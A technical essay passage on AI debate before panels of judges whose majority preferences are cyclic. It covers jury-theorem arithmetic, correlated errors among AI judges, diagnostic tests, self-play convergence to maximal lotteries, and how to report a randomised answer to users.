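The worked panel's rankings don't determine which answer is nearest to the judges. Frank's proof that 2.5 is exact for his rule uses distances that can be applied here. For any chosen answer, say G, every judge is at distance 1 from G and from each answer the judge prefers to G, and at distance 3 from the rest. These distances fit all eleven rankings, and G has the lowest average distance from the judges, at 1, compared with 17/11 for F and 23/11 for T. Choosing T or F instead makes that answer the nearest, with the same rankings. The maximal lottery's expected average distance is 1.67 times the minimum if G is nearest, 1.44 times if T is, and 1.89 times if F is, all well below 3.

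When eleven people with different tastes choose a restaurant, they want to minimise the distance from their preferences, so low distortion is valuable. Low distortion can also be useful for a factual question if the judges' errors scatter around the truth. Judges who estimate how long the server was down may guess too high or too low, and an answer near the middle of their estimates will probably be close to correct.

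Errors that many judges share have the opposite effect. If six of the eleven trust the same misleading log file, they may all be close to G, and G may have the lowest cost of the three. Even a rule with a distortion of 1, which no rule can achieve from rankings alone, would then choose G every time.

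## Finding out why the panel is cyclic

A cycle among T, F and G can arise for three reasons. The judges may have made unrelated mistakes that happened to produce a cycle. Many of them may have made the same mistake, such as trusting a misleading log file. Or the question may have no true answer, and the judges may want different things. Adding judges corrects unrelated mistakes, can make shared mistakes worse, and does not settle a difference of values, so a developer should find the cause before trying to fix the panel.

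### Chance errors

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why more judges can help. Suppose judges vote between two options, one of which is better, and each judge independently picks the better one with probability p > 1/2. As the number of judges grows, the probability that the majority picks the better option approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 judges and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

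Meir and Ghalme (2025) point out in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* that the theorem also assumes that everyone votes, or at least that whether someone votes does not depend on which option they favour. If 60 of 100 judges favour T over G but half of those 60 skip the vote, G wins by 40 to 30. Meir and Ghalme prove that when people vote only if they think their vote might matter, in some cases the better option wins just half the time, however large the group.

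For a debate with three answers, the theorem applies to T against F and to T against G, but not to F against G, because both are false. Let r be the probability that the majority is right on a pair that includes T. The probability that at least one of the two majorities is wrong is then at most 2(1 − r), or k(1 − r) with k false answers, even if errors on different pairs are related. For judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, the bound for two false answers is 49 per cent with eleven judges and 4 per cent with 101. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value, about 380 such judges are enough for T to beat all of 20 false answers 99 per cent of the time, and each doubling of the number of false answers adds only about 35 judges.

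We can work out T's expected share under a majority verdict by assuming that the three votes are independent and that F is equally likely to beat or lose to G.

- T beats both false answers with probability r² and gets all the probability.
- T beats one and loses to the other with probability 2r(1 − r). Half the time, the answer that T beats also beats the answer that T loses to. That makes a cycle, and T gets 1/3. Otherwise a false answer beats everything and T gets 0.
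- T loses to both with probability (1 − r)² and gets 0.

T's expected share is therefore r² + r(1 − r)/3. For one judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, this is 0.44. Eleven such judges raise r to 0.75 and T's share to about 0.63. Cycles contribute only 0.06 of that, and the rest comes from panels on which T beats both rivals. Cycles occur on 19 per cent of these panels. Vote-share scoring would change T's share only on those, so T's expected share would be between 0.57 and 0.75.

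Treating the votes on different pairs as independent is a simplification. A judge with a consistent ranking never produces a cycle, yet the formula gives a single judge a 24 per cent chance of producing one. A judge who understands why T is right will tend to prefer it to both F and G. If the votes on T against F and T against G were always right or wrong together, T's share would be r, or 0.75 with eleven judges.

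Debaters who search for false answers that beat T reduce T's share. Suppose a debater can try 20 false answers, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of beating T with a panel of eleven judges. T would beat all 20 about 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent if the panel had 101 judges.

### Shared errors

If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right about a pair, the jury theorem works in reverse, and a larger panel is more certain to get that pair wrong. Suppose each judge prefers T to F with probability 0.6 but prefers T to G with probability only 0.45, because many of them have read the same misleading log. The other assumptions stay the same. (If the majority is right with probability r on one pair and s on the other, T's expected share is rs + (r + s − 2rs)/6.)

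| Judges | T's share if judges are right 60% of the time on both pairs | T's share if they are right 60% of the time against F and 45% against G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.17 |

A very large panel of the misled judges is certain to prefer T to F and G to T. If it also prefers F to G, the cycle is permanent and T stays at 1/3. If it prefers G to F, G beats everything and T gets 0. The 0.17 in the table is the average of these two results. So if a cycle disappears on a larger panel and leaves a clear winner, that doesn't prove the winner is true.

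AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the human majority as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

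Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The same measure came to 5.8 for human annotators. (Humans may have an unfair advantage here, because a model that avoids a mistake most people make counts as wrong.)

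By this formula, a panel of eleven such models is also equivalent to about 2.2 votes. Three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would give T an expected share of 0.50, so an AI panel of eleven would probably give T a share closer to 0.50 than to 0.63.

Drawing more votes from one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), single-model juries had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

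### Different values

If the judges want different things, as when choosing a restaurant, their majority can be cyclic even if no judge makes a mistake. A larger panel then only measures the population's tastes more precisely, so if the population is cyclic, a large enough panel almost certainly will be too.

Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training on human feedback treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors in judging a single truth. This is reasonable when the disagreements do come from chance errors, but when raters disagree about values, it hides a choice about whose preferences count. In that case, the maximal lottery is a compromise between the judges, and there is no true answer whose probability a developer should try to raise.

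Many questions mix facts and values, so judges who agree on all the facts could still form a cycle. For example, the answer to "Which bug should we fix first?" depends on which bug caused the crash and on how much the company cares about cost and speed.

### Telling the causes apart

We can learn little from the votes of eleven judges alone. The most lopsided vote on the worked panel is 8 to 3 for F over G, and eleven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 23 per cent of the time. G beat T by 6 to 5, the closest result possible with eleven judges. Four tests give more information.

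| Test | Chance errors | Shared errors | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the panel | The cycle usually disappears | The cycle stays, or a false answer beats all others | The cycle stays if the wider population has one |
| Repeat the debate | Close votes change | The same majorities return | The same majorities return |
| Check each judge | Some judges may be cyclic | Judges are mostly consistent, unless copies of one model share a cycle | Judges are consistent |
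| Split the panel by group | Groups differ only by chance | Groups differ in what they have read or believe | Groups differ in what they want |

The developer can **enlarge the panel** to see whether the cycle survives, without knowing which answer is true. If judges in general prefer T to G with probability 0.6, a new panel of 101 will put T ahead 98 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.45, G will still win 84 per cent of the time. The new judges should be different people or very different models, since more copies of the old ones will mostly repeat their errors.

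**Repeating the debate.** A judge may have voted wrongly because one debater argued badly that day. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33 per cent the judge had stopped the debate too early. A new debate could correct either kind of mistake.

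If a cycle does return, its direction matters, because chance errors should produce cycles in both directions when the three answers are about equally convincing. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) lists a rock-paper-scissors pattern that recurs across samples as a possible sign of a genuine cycle. The paper's method discards votes that look inconsistent, on the assumption that cycles come mainly from random error, so it may discard valid preferences when that assumption is wrong. The method is also less able to tell random errors from valid preferences when there are only three answers.

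With AI judges, each repetition should also swap the order of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models and found that swapping the order reversed 55.4 per cent of verdicts. If a judge picks an answer with probability p whatever the order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so random noise can't explain this rate. Many of these verdicts must have depended on position. If a cycle disappears after averaging over both orders, the developer can attribute it to the layout of the transcript rather than to T, F and G.

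Each judge should vote on all three pairs, since otherwise nobody can tell whether that judge is cyclic. If only the vote totals survive, they can still show that some judges are cyclic. A consistent judge adds at most 1 to the sum of the three margins in a cycle, while a judge who votes for the cycle itself adds 3. If the sum exceeds the number of judges, the number of cyclic judges is at least half the excess. On the worked panel, the sum is 9 and there are eleven judges, so the totals don't show that any judge is cyclic.

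With more answers, a developer can use the coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply to AI judges in *Can LLMs Rank?*. It is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible, so a judge with no cycles scores 1. The number of cyclic triples among n answers is the total number of triples, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all the answers, where w is an answer's number of wins. If one of four answers wins three times and the others win once each, there is 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triple out of a possible two, and the judge scores 0.5.

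Repeating the judgements is a separate test. A judge that makes up a new random ranking each time scores 1 on every run, even though its rankings change between runs. A judge that always gives the same cycle is perfectly repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on four datasets, three about housing for homeless people and one about emergency patients. The Qwen model had the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but the least consistent judgements on three. A panel of copies of such a model might return the same cycle by a large majority every time.

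Splitting the panel into groups can help identify the cause of a cycle. Suppose the six judges who prefer G to T all read the misleading log, and the other five did not. The five all rank the answers T, F, G. Among the six, G beats T by 6 to 0, F beats T by 4 to 2, and F ties with G. Neither group has a cycle on its own, which suggests that the log caused the panel's cycle. If the developer then shows the six that the log is wrong and at least one of them moves T above G, T becomes a Condorcet winner. If they accept the correction but still prefer G because that bug is easier to fix, they disagree with the other five about values or have answered a different question.

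The developer should group the judges by something recorded before the vote, such as what each judge read. Grouping them by their votes proves nothing, because if each judge's ranking is consistent, putting judges with the same ranking together always produces groups without cycles. For AI panels, model family is an obvious way to split. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

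If the groups want different things, a developer can solve a separate game for each. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning an equilibrium that varies with the context, which can include the user group. The method corrects for a bias that arises when people in each context compare only some of the options. Separate games make sense for restaurants, but for the crashed server they would give each group the answer it already believes.

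### How often cycles occur

Most elections have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one, but those polls had far fewer voters.

A Condorcet winner can be missing because two options tie, even without a cycle. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner and another 8 per cent had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to another. For rankings of cities, that share was 35 per cent.

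These people were voting on things like candidates and cities, not judging arguments about facts. No published study appears to have measured how often majorities of human raters are cyclic about AI answers to factual questions. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three raters rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But this includes cycles among bad answers that lose to every better answer and that debaters would never state.

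There is more evidence about individual AI judges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, depending on the model. But eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. On its worst document, Mistral Small was cyclic on 30 per cent of triples, more than the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. A judge that is rarely cyclic on average can therefore still be useless on a few questions.

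For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. These rates seem to count only triples in which the first two comparisons formed a chain that the third could contradict, such as A over B and B over C. If the order of the answers was random, the rates correspond to about 2, 4 and 6 per cent of all triples, which is close to what Gupta and Kumar found.

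Cycles are more common when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout, perhaps because it could not detect the differences and its biases determined its judgements instead. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that when voters' rankings are random, majority cycles are also most likely if every pair is nearly tied. If three near-ties behave like independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible results are cycles. Debaters trained against each other may well produce about equally persuasive answers, so cycles could be more common in debate than in ordinary votes.

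### Debates before biased judges and panels

No published experiment appears to have run debate before a panel whose majority is cyclic. Existing experiments use two answers at a time, so they can measure the errors that might produce a cycle but not the cycle itself.

Human judges usually do better with debate than with a single adviser who may be lying. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent of the time after questioning one adviser. Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 was the debater or adviser. If a single judge were 84 per cent accurate against each of two false answers, the formula for chance errors would give T an expected share of 0.75.

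Debate seems to help least where judges share a false belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after hearing a single adviser. Sceptical judges did about equally well with either method.

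Worse, Carro and colleagues found that debate hardened the beliefs of judges in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges prompted to hold a true belief about the topic went from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent accuracy after the debate, while those prompted to hold a false one fell from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent. This does not happen with every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The experimenters had put these beliefs in the prompt, and a model may treat such an instruction differently from a mistake of its own.

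Discussion among the judges can correct errors if the judges are different enough. In the same experiments, it raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

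Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, also got mixed results when AI judges discussed their verdicts. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognise the response that follows instructions, Gemini-2.0-Flash judges scored 81.8 per cent with discussion and 77.8 with a majority vote. But on the reasoning test BIG-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B judges scored 74.0 per cent with discussion and 81.8 with the vote. Hu and colleagues prove that discussion should beat voting, but their proof assumes that the judges' responses are independent given how they understand the task, which is false when judges share biases.

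An experiment on cycles would need at least three answers per question, the same judges on every pair, and a record of their votes before any discussion. With three answers, both speaking orders and eleven judges, each question would require six debates and 66 verdicts.

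## Whether self-play training reaches the equilibrium

For the worked panel under vote-share scoring, a linear program directly gives the maximal lottery, which is T 5/9, F 1/9 and G 3/9. A language model in training instead gives answers and becomes slightly more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Developers usually train debaters by self-play, with a copy of the model as the opponent, so the opponent changes as the model learns. Some common training methods never settle at the lottery.

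### Best replies go round in a circle

In the simplest kind of self-play, each new version of the model learns the best reply to the version before it. Suppose the first version always states T. Six of the eleven judges prefer G to T, so the second version states G. F beats G by 8 to 3, so the third states F. T beats F, so the fourth states T again, and the cycle repeats until training ends. The finished model always states the same answer, and that answer depends on when the developer stopped training.

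Over many rounds, each answer comes up a third of the time. That is the equilibrium under majority-verdict scoring, but not under vote-share scoring, because the best reply to the latest version is the same whether it wins by one vote or by five. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, corrects this by replying to the mixture of all earlier versions. On the worked panel, starting with T and choosing T in a tie, it states T, G and F once each, then T seven times, G five times and F three times. After 18 rounds the totals are 8 for T, 6 for G and 4 for F, or 44, 33 and 22 per cent. These frequencies converge to the equilibrium in any game of this kind, but each new version still states just one answer.

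Irving and colleagues feared that training would become unstable because honest agents would forget how to expose lies. The cycle from T to G to F happens even if both debaters always argue perfectly. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can have an old version of the model defend T against G. If the old version wins and the current one loses, the current one has forgotten something. If both lose, the judges' votes are the likelier cause.

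### The average settles, but the latest model may not

Actual training changes a model gradually, which is closer to the multiplicative weights method. In each round, this method computes every answer's average margin m against the current mixture, multiplies the answer's probability by 2 to the power m, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If T, F and G each start with probability 1/3, the average margin is 2/3 for T and F and −4/3 for G. T and F therefore each gain a factor of 4 on G, and the next mixture is 4/9 T, 4/9 F and 1/9 G.

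| Round | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.0006% | 48% |
| 14 | 6% | 0.7% | 93% |
| 17 | 2% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 58% | 42% | 0.001% |
| Average of rounds 1 to 18 | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Maximal lottery | 56% | 11% | 33% |

The model still cycles from T to G to F and back to T. But its average mixture over the first 18 rounds is closer to the maximal lottery than the mixture in any one of those rounds is.

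Smaller steps would slow the circling but not stop it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p*(a) × log(p*(a)/p(a)) over all answers, measures the distance from the lottery p* to the current mixture p. An update changes this distance by the logarithm of the rescaling factor, minus a multiple of the lottery's average margin against the current mixture. That margin is 0 because all three answers break even against the lottery. The rescaling factor is the average of 2 to the power m. Since m itself averages 0, the factor is more than 1, and the update moves the mixture further from the lottery, unless every m is 0.

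The average behaves better because multiplicative weights, with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, is a no-regret method, which means that in the long run no single answer would have gained more per round than the method did. In self-play the model gains 0 per round, since both sides use the same mixture. Any fixed answer's average gain per round over the whole history must therefore shrink towards 0, and this equals its gain against the average mixture. An average mixture that no answer beats is a maximal lottery. After 18 rounds in the example, always stating T would gain 0.3 votes per debate against the average mixture, compared with 2.9 votes against the model of round 17.

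To use the average, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each question. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive for large language models because of the storage and computation the old versions require. Recently, most researchers have therefore sought last-iterate convergence, in which the latest model itself approaches the equilibrium.

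A real model could also settle on G permanently. In round 10 of the table, F's probability is about 6 in a million. A real model is trained only on the answers it produces, so it might never produce F again, and then training could not reinforce F even though F now beats G. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by making the model explore more.

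### Training a language model by comparison with itself

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies this game to language models. A standard reward model cannot represent a cycle, so Munos and colleagues train a preference model to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one response to another. The language model and an opponent each write a response, and the language model's reward is the estimated probability that its response is preferred. The reward is therefore a vote share, and the two players answer simultaneously, unlike in leader-follower training.

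The opponent can be the current model, which gives ordinary self-play, or the starting model, from before this training. Munos and colleagues' main method, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the two, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities. In tests on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, the blend that worked best gave the starting model a weight of one eighth. The resulting summaries won 59 per cent of comparisons with those from ordinary self-play, 60 per cent with those from standard training with a reward model, and 84 per cent with those from a model trained only to beat the starting model.

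That model beat all 13 others in the test, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. The other results include a cycle in which standard training beat self-play, self-play beat a model that averaged past versions, and the averaged model beat standard training, each by about 51 to 49. Margins this small may be due to chance. The tests also can't show how close any model came to equilibrium, since a model that beats 13 rivals may still lose to one that nobody has trained.

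*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) and several other methods are designed to reach the same equilibrium. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this makes the optimisation problem harder, and that the latest model needs careful, conservative updates to converge.

### How near the colour experiment came

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the exact solution of this training objective without any penalty is the maximal lottery, if a person who is indifferent between two responses counts as half a vote for each. The result also holds for data that record only which response people picked, if indifferent people pick at random. People who tend to pick whichever response comes first would break that condition, so the order of the responses needs to be random too.

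The proof describes the equilibrium but leaves open whether training reaches it. In the colour experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 2,048 comparisons drawn from three voters, and it came to name each colour about a third of the time. A copy trained with a reward model named green every time.

However, equal thirds is easy to reach. The researchers rewarded the model for varying its answers and filled 10 per cent of each training batch with colours chosen uniformly at random, which also kept any colour from disappearing. Their algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the versions from training, so it relies on the average converging, and even the simple circle of best replies averages to equal thirds.

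A second experiment shows that the method does more than spread its answers evenly. Three of five voters ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the other two ranked red first, green second and blue third. The model named blue, the Condorcet winner, almost every time, while a model trained the standard way chose red. A panel with unequal margins, such as the one in the worked example, would be a stricter test, because a model could reach the probabilities 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9 only by responding to the sizes of the majorities.

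### What a penalty does to the weights

The colour experiment also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the one from which training started. Halpern and colleagues note that deployed versions of Nash learning include it. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium. Its formula resembles the Leader's in leader-follower training:

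p(a) ∝ ref(a) × exp(w(a)/τ),

where ref is the reference model, τ is again the strength of the penalty, and w(a) is the average vote share of a against the mixture p itself instead of a Follower's reply. Since p appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically. For the worked panel it gives the following shares of T, F and G.

| Penalty τ | Reference states each answer equally often | Reference states F 90% of the time, T and G 5% each |
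|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48%, 30%, 22% | 17%, 82%, 1% |
| 0.01 | 58%, 13%, 30% | 64%, 14%, 23% |
| 0.001 | 56%, 11%, 33% | 57%, 11%, 32% |

With the strongest penalty, a model that starts out biased towards F still states F 82 per cent of the time after training, although T beats F by 7 votes to 4. Training has worked as designed, but the result mostly reflects the reference model. With τ = 0.01, the same starting model ends up stating T with a higher probability than the maximal lottery assigns it. A bias towards the false answer F can therefore make the true answer T more likely, because T beats F.

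### Making the latest model converge

The penalty's constant pull towards the reference model can also counteract the outward drift of multiplicative weights. Each Nash-MD update mixes a little of the reference model into the current model before adjusting for vote shares. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the latest model is at most 8/(τ²(n + 1)) after n updates. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 therefore takes about 80,000 updates when τ is 0.1 and 8 million when τ is 0.01. Actual convergence may be much faster, but there is still a trade-off, since a weaker penalty brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the unpenalised one but does less to counteract the drift.

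*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids the conflict by repeatedly replacing the reference model. It solves the game with a fairly strong penalty, makes the solution the new reference, and solves again. The solutions converge to the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. On the worked panel with τ = 0.1 and an even start, T's share in the first four solutions is 48, 60, 68 and 70 per cent. The share overshoots its equilibrium value of 56 per cent and must later fall, but each solution is closer to the lottery as a whole than the one before.

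Another method, from Zhou and colleagues, looks ahead. It takes a trial step, works out how each answer would do against the resulting mixture, and uses those results to update the model as it was before that step. Each update therefore accounts for where the opponent is heading, which dampens the circling. With exact vote shares and a small enough penalty, the latest model comes within any chosen distance ε of the original equilibrium in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε measures how much an opponent could gain.

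Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Their best version won 77 per cent of comparisons with the starting model and beat the models from five other methods, though it only narrowly beat the strongest of them. They describe the preferences as non-transitive because a model trained with magnetic preference optimisation beat one trained with Nash-MD but did worse than it against the starting model. Both models beat the starting model, so these results do not form a majority cycle.

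*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty and uses an "optimistic" form of multiplicative weights, which predicts the next round's results from the last round's. After an initial period of oscillation, the latest mixture approaches the equilibrium at an exponential rate. Under the paper's condition on step size, an average lead of one vote in the worked panel may raise an answer's weight by at most about 10 per cent per round, whereas in the table of rounds above it doubled the weight.

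Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every available answer some probability. The equilibrium for T, F and G does this, but adding the fourth answer H, which gets no probability, violates the condition. Almost everything a language model could write would also get no probability. An earlier theorem, by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues, requires only that the equilibrium be unique, which an odd number of judges guarantees. But for three answers with a smallest equilibrium probability of 1/9, its bound on the initial period includes a factor of 3³⁶, or about 10¹⁷. A bound that large offers no practical assurance, even if the method usually works much sooner.

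In tests on random tables with 10 or 100 options, the optimistic method came closer to equilibrium than the other methods, while methods with a penalty stopped improving at a distance from equilibrium set by the penalty. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat the result with a large language model.

### An urn that finds the lottery

A maximal lottery can also emerge without anyone adjusting probabilities. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn of balls, each labeled with an answer. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, decides which answer is better, relabels the other ball with that answer, and puts both back. Occasionally, instead of a vote, a random ball gets a random label.

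With many balls and few random relabellings, the proportions in the urn and among the winning answers are close to a maximal lottery most of the time, whatever the urn's starting proportions. If a worked-panel urn holds equal numbers of T, F and G balls, the expected change per round is +0.04 balls each for T and F, and −0.08 for G. T and F also gain and G loses in the first round of multiplicative weights. The random relabellings act like a mild penalty with an even reference model, and they bring back answers that have died out. Without them, every answer but one would eventually disappear permanently.

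Brandl and Brandt simulated the process for an evenly balanced cycle of three answers, using 5,000 balls that all started with the same label. Over 500,000 rounds, the three labels moved close to equal shares of the urn and mostly stayed there. They also simulated a panel whose maximal lottery gives four answers probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, using 50,000 balls and 10 million rounds. The process needs far fewer balls and rounds when there is a Condorcet winner. In one run with 50 balls, at least 90 per cent carried the winner's label from round 177 onwards, except in three rounds.

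Small changes to the rules can affect whether the urn converges and to what. If all the voters decide each comparison by majority, the urn approaches the equilibrium under majority-verdict scoring instead. If the voter adds a new ball for the winner and leaves the loser unchanged, neither the urn's proportions nor their average over time converges. A developer who kept adding winning answers to a training set without removing the losing ones might run into the same problem.

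To use the urn for debate, one would hold a debate on each pair of balls drawn and let one random judge decide. Half a million debates is far more than it takes to solve a game with three answers, since the table of margins needs only three pairings, each judged by the full panel. The urn is more useful as a model of a population of debaters who copy whoever beats them, none of whom needs to know the margins.

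### Checking a trained debater

The language model experiments described so far compared finished responses, with no arguments between them, so they are only indirect evidence about debate. Their preference models also stayed fixed during training, whereas in a debate the margins change as the debaters learn to argue, and the equilibrium changes with them. Researchers have used self-play on actual debates, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but judge accuracy does not show how often a debater would state each answer, so a developer has to measure that directly.

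The first check is to ask the trained model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and compare their frequencies with the computed lottery. With 1,000 samples, T's frequency should be within about 3 percentage points of the model's true probability 95 per cent of the time. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, must be the same as in training. If each answer were a single word-like unit of text, halving the temperature would change frequencies of 56, 11 and 33 per cent to 71, 3 and 26 per cent. Testing several versions of the model from late in training also helps. If their frequencies differ widely but average out to the lottery, the model is probably still circling the equilibrium.

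A second check is whether any answer beats the sampled mixture. Suppose the model states T 48 per cent of the time, F 30 per cent and G 22 per cent. Always stating T would then win by an average of 3 × 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.68 votes per debate, with 53 per cent of the votes. Chen and colleagues use the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best answer's vote share exceeds one half. The gap is about 0.06 here and 0 at a maximal lottery. This check is more informative than the frequencies alone, because a mixture can differ noticeably from the lottery and still be hard to exploit. For example, if the model states T 60 per cent of the time, F 10 per cent and G 30 per cent, an opponent can win by an average of at most 0.1 votes per debate.

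Neither check can find an answer that is missing from the table. To look for one, the developer can freeze the trained model and train a new debater to beat it, using full debates and the same panel. Even an answer that beats the old lottery may be hard to notice. One example is T', the right bug with a false detail added, on the panel where it loses to G by only one vote. T' drives T out of the equilibrium, but it wins only 51.5 per cent of the votes against the old lottery, and it would take about 4,400 independent verdicts for that lead to reach two standard errors.

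## Deciding what to do with a randomised answer

Suppose the debaters have reached the maximal lottery for the worked panel, and the developer cannot recruit more judges or trace the cause of the cycle. A user still wants to know which bug crashed the server. The table shows how often each response gives the user the correct answer if that answer is T, as before, and how often it would if the correct answer were F or G and the votes were the same.

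| Response | Truth is T | Truth is F | Truth is G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one answer from the lottery | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| Publish all three answers with their weights | In the list, at 5/9 | In the list, at 1/9 | In the list, at 3/9 |
| Name the answer a deterministic rule picks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the three columns, a fixed answer is right a third of the time, the same as a randomly drawn one. To prefer one answer on a factual question, the developer needs some reason to think that the truth is more likely to be in, say, T's position than in F's or G's. The votes provide such a reason only when combined with an assumption about how judges make mistakes.

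### Drawing one answer

The trained system's opening answer is a draw from the lottery. A user who takes it sees one answer, stated as confidently as any other, with no sign that the panel was split. Asking again can reveal the split, since two independent draws differ 57 per cent of the time and five include at least two different answers 94 per cent of the time.

Brandl and colleagues expect most people to reject a lottery in a presidential election but to accept one when a small group votes repeatedly on where to meet. They think acceptance depends partly on how random the outcome is and how much the voters dislike risk. Over many votes the results average out, so a cautious voter has less reason to insist on certainty. In one of their examples, coworkers use a maximal lottery to choose a lunch place every day. If T, F and G were restaurants, the eleven judges would go to T for five lunches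 in nine on average, to G for three and to F for one. The group could also skip the draw and treat the weights as shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget.

The server crashed once, for one reason, so there is nothing to average. If the developer can assign probabilities to the three answers being true, naming the most likely one is right at least as often as drawing one at random, because a draw's success rate is a weighted average of those probabilities. Randomising protects a debater from an opponent who would exploit a fixed answer, but the user asking about the server is not an opponent.

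### Publishing the weights

A developer could instead tell the user that the panel was cyclic and list T at 56 per cent, G at 33 and F at 11. This is more honest than a single draw, but many users will misread the weights as probabilities of being true. Each answer's weight depends on the vote between the other two. Under the error model described below, with judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, F is almost three times as likely as G to be the best answer, although G has three times F's weight.

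Publishing the three vote counts is more useful than publishing the weights. The counts are 7 to 4, 8 to 3 and 6 to 5, so a user can see that T would beat both other answers if one judge switched sides in the 6 to 5 vote.

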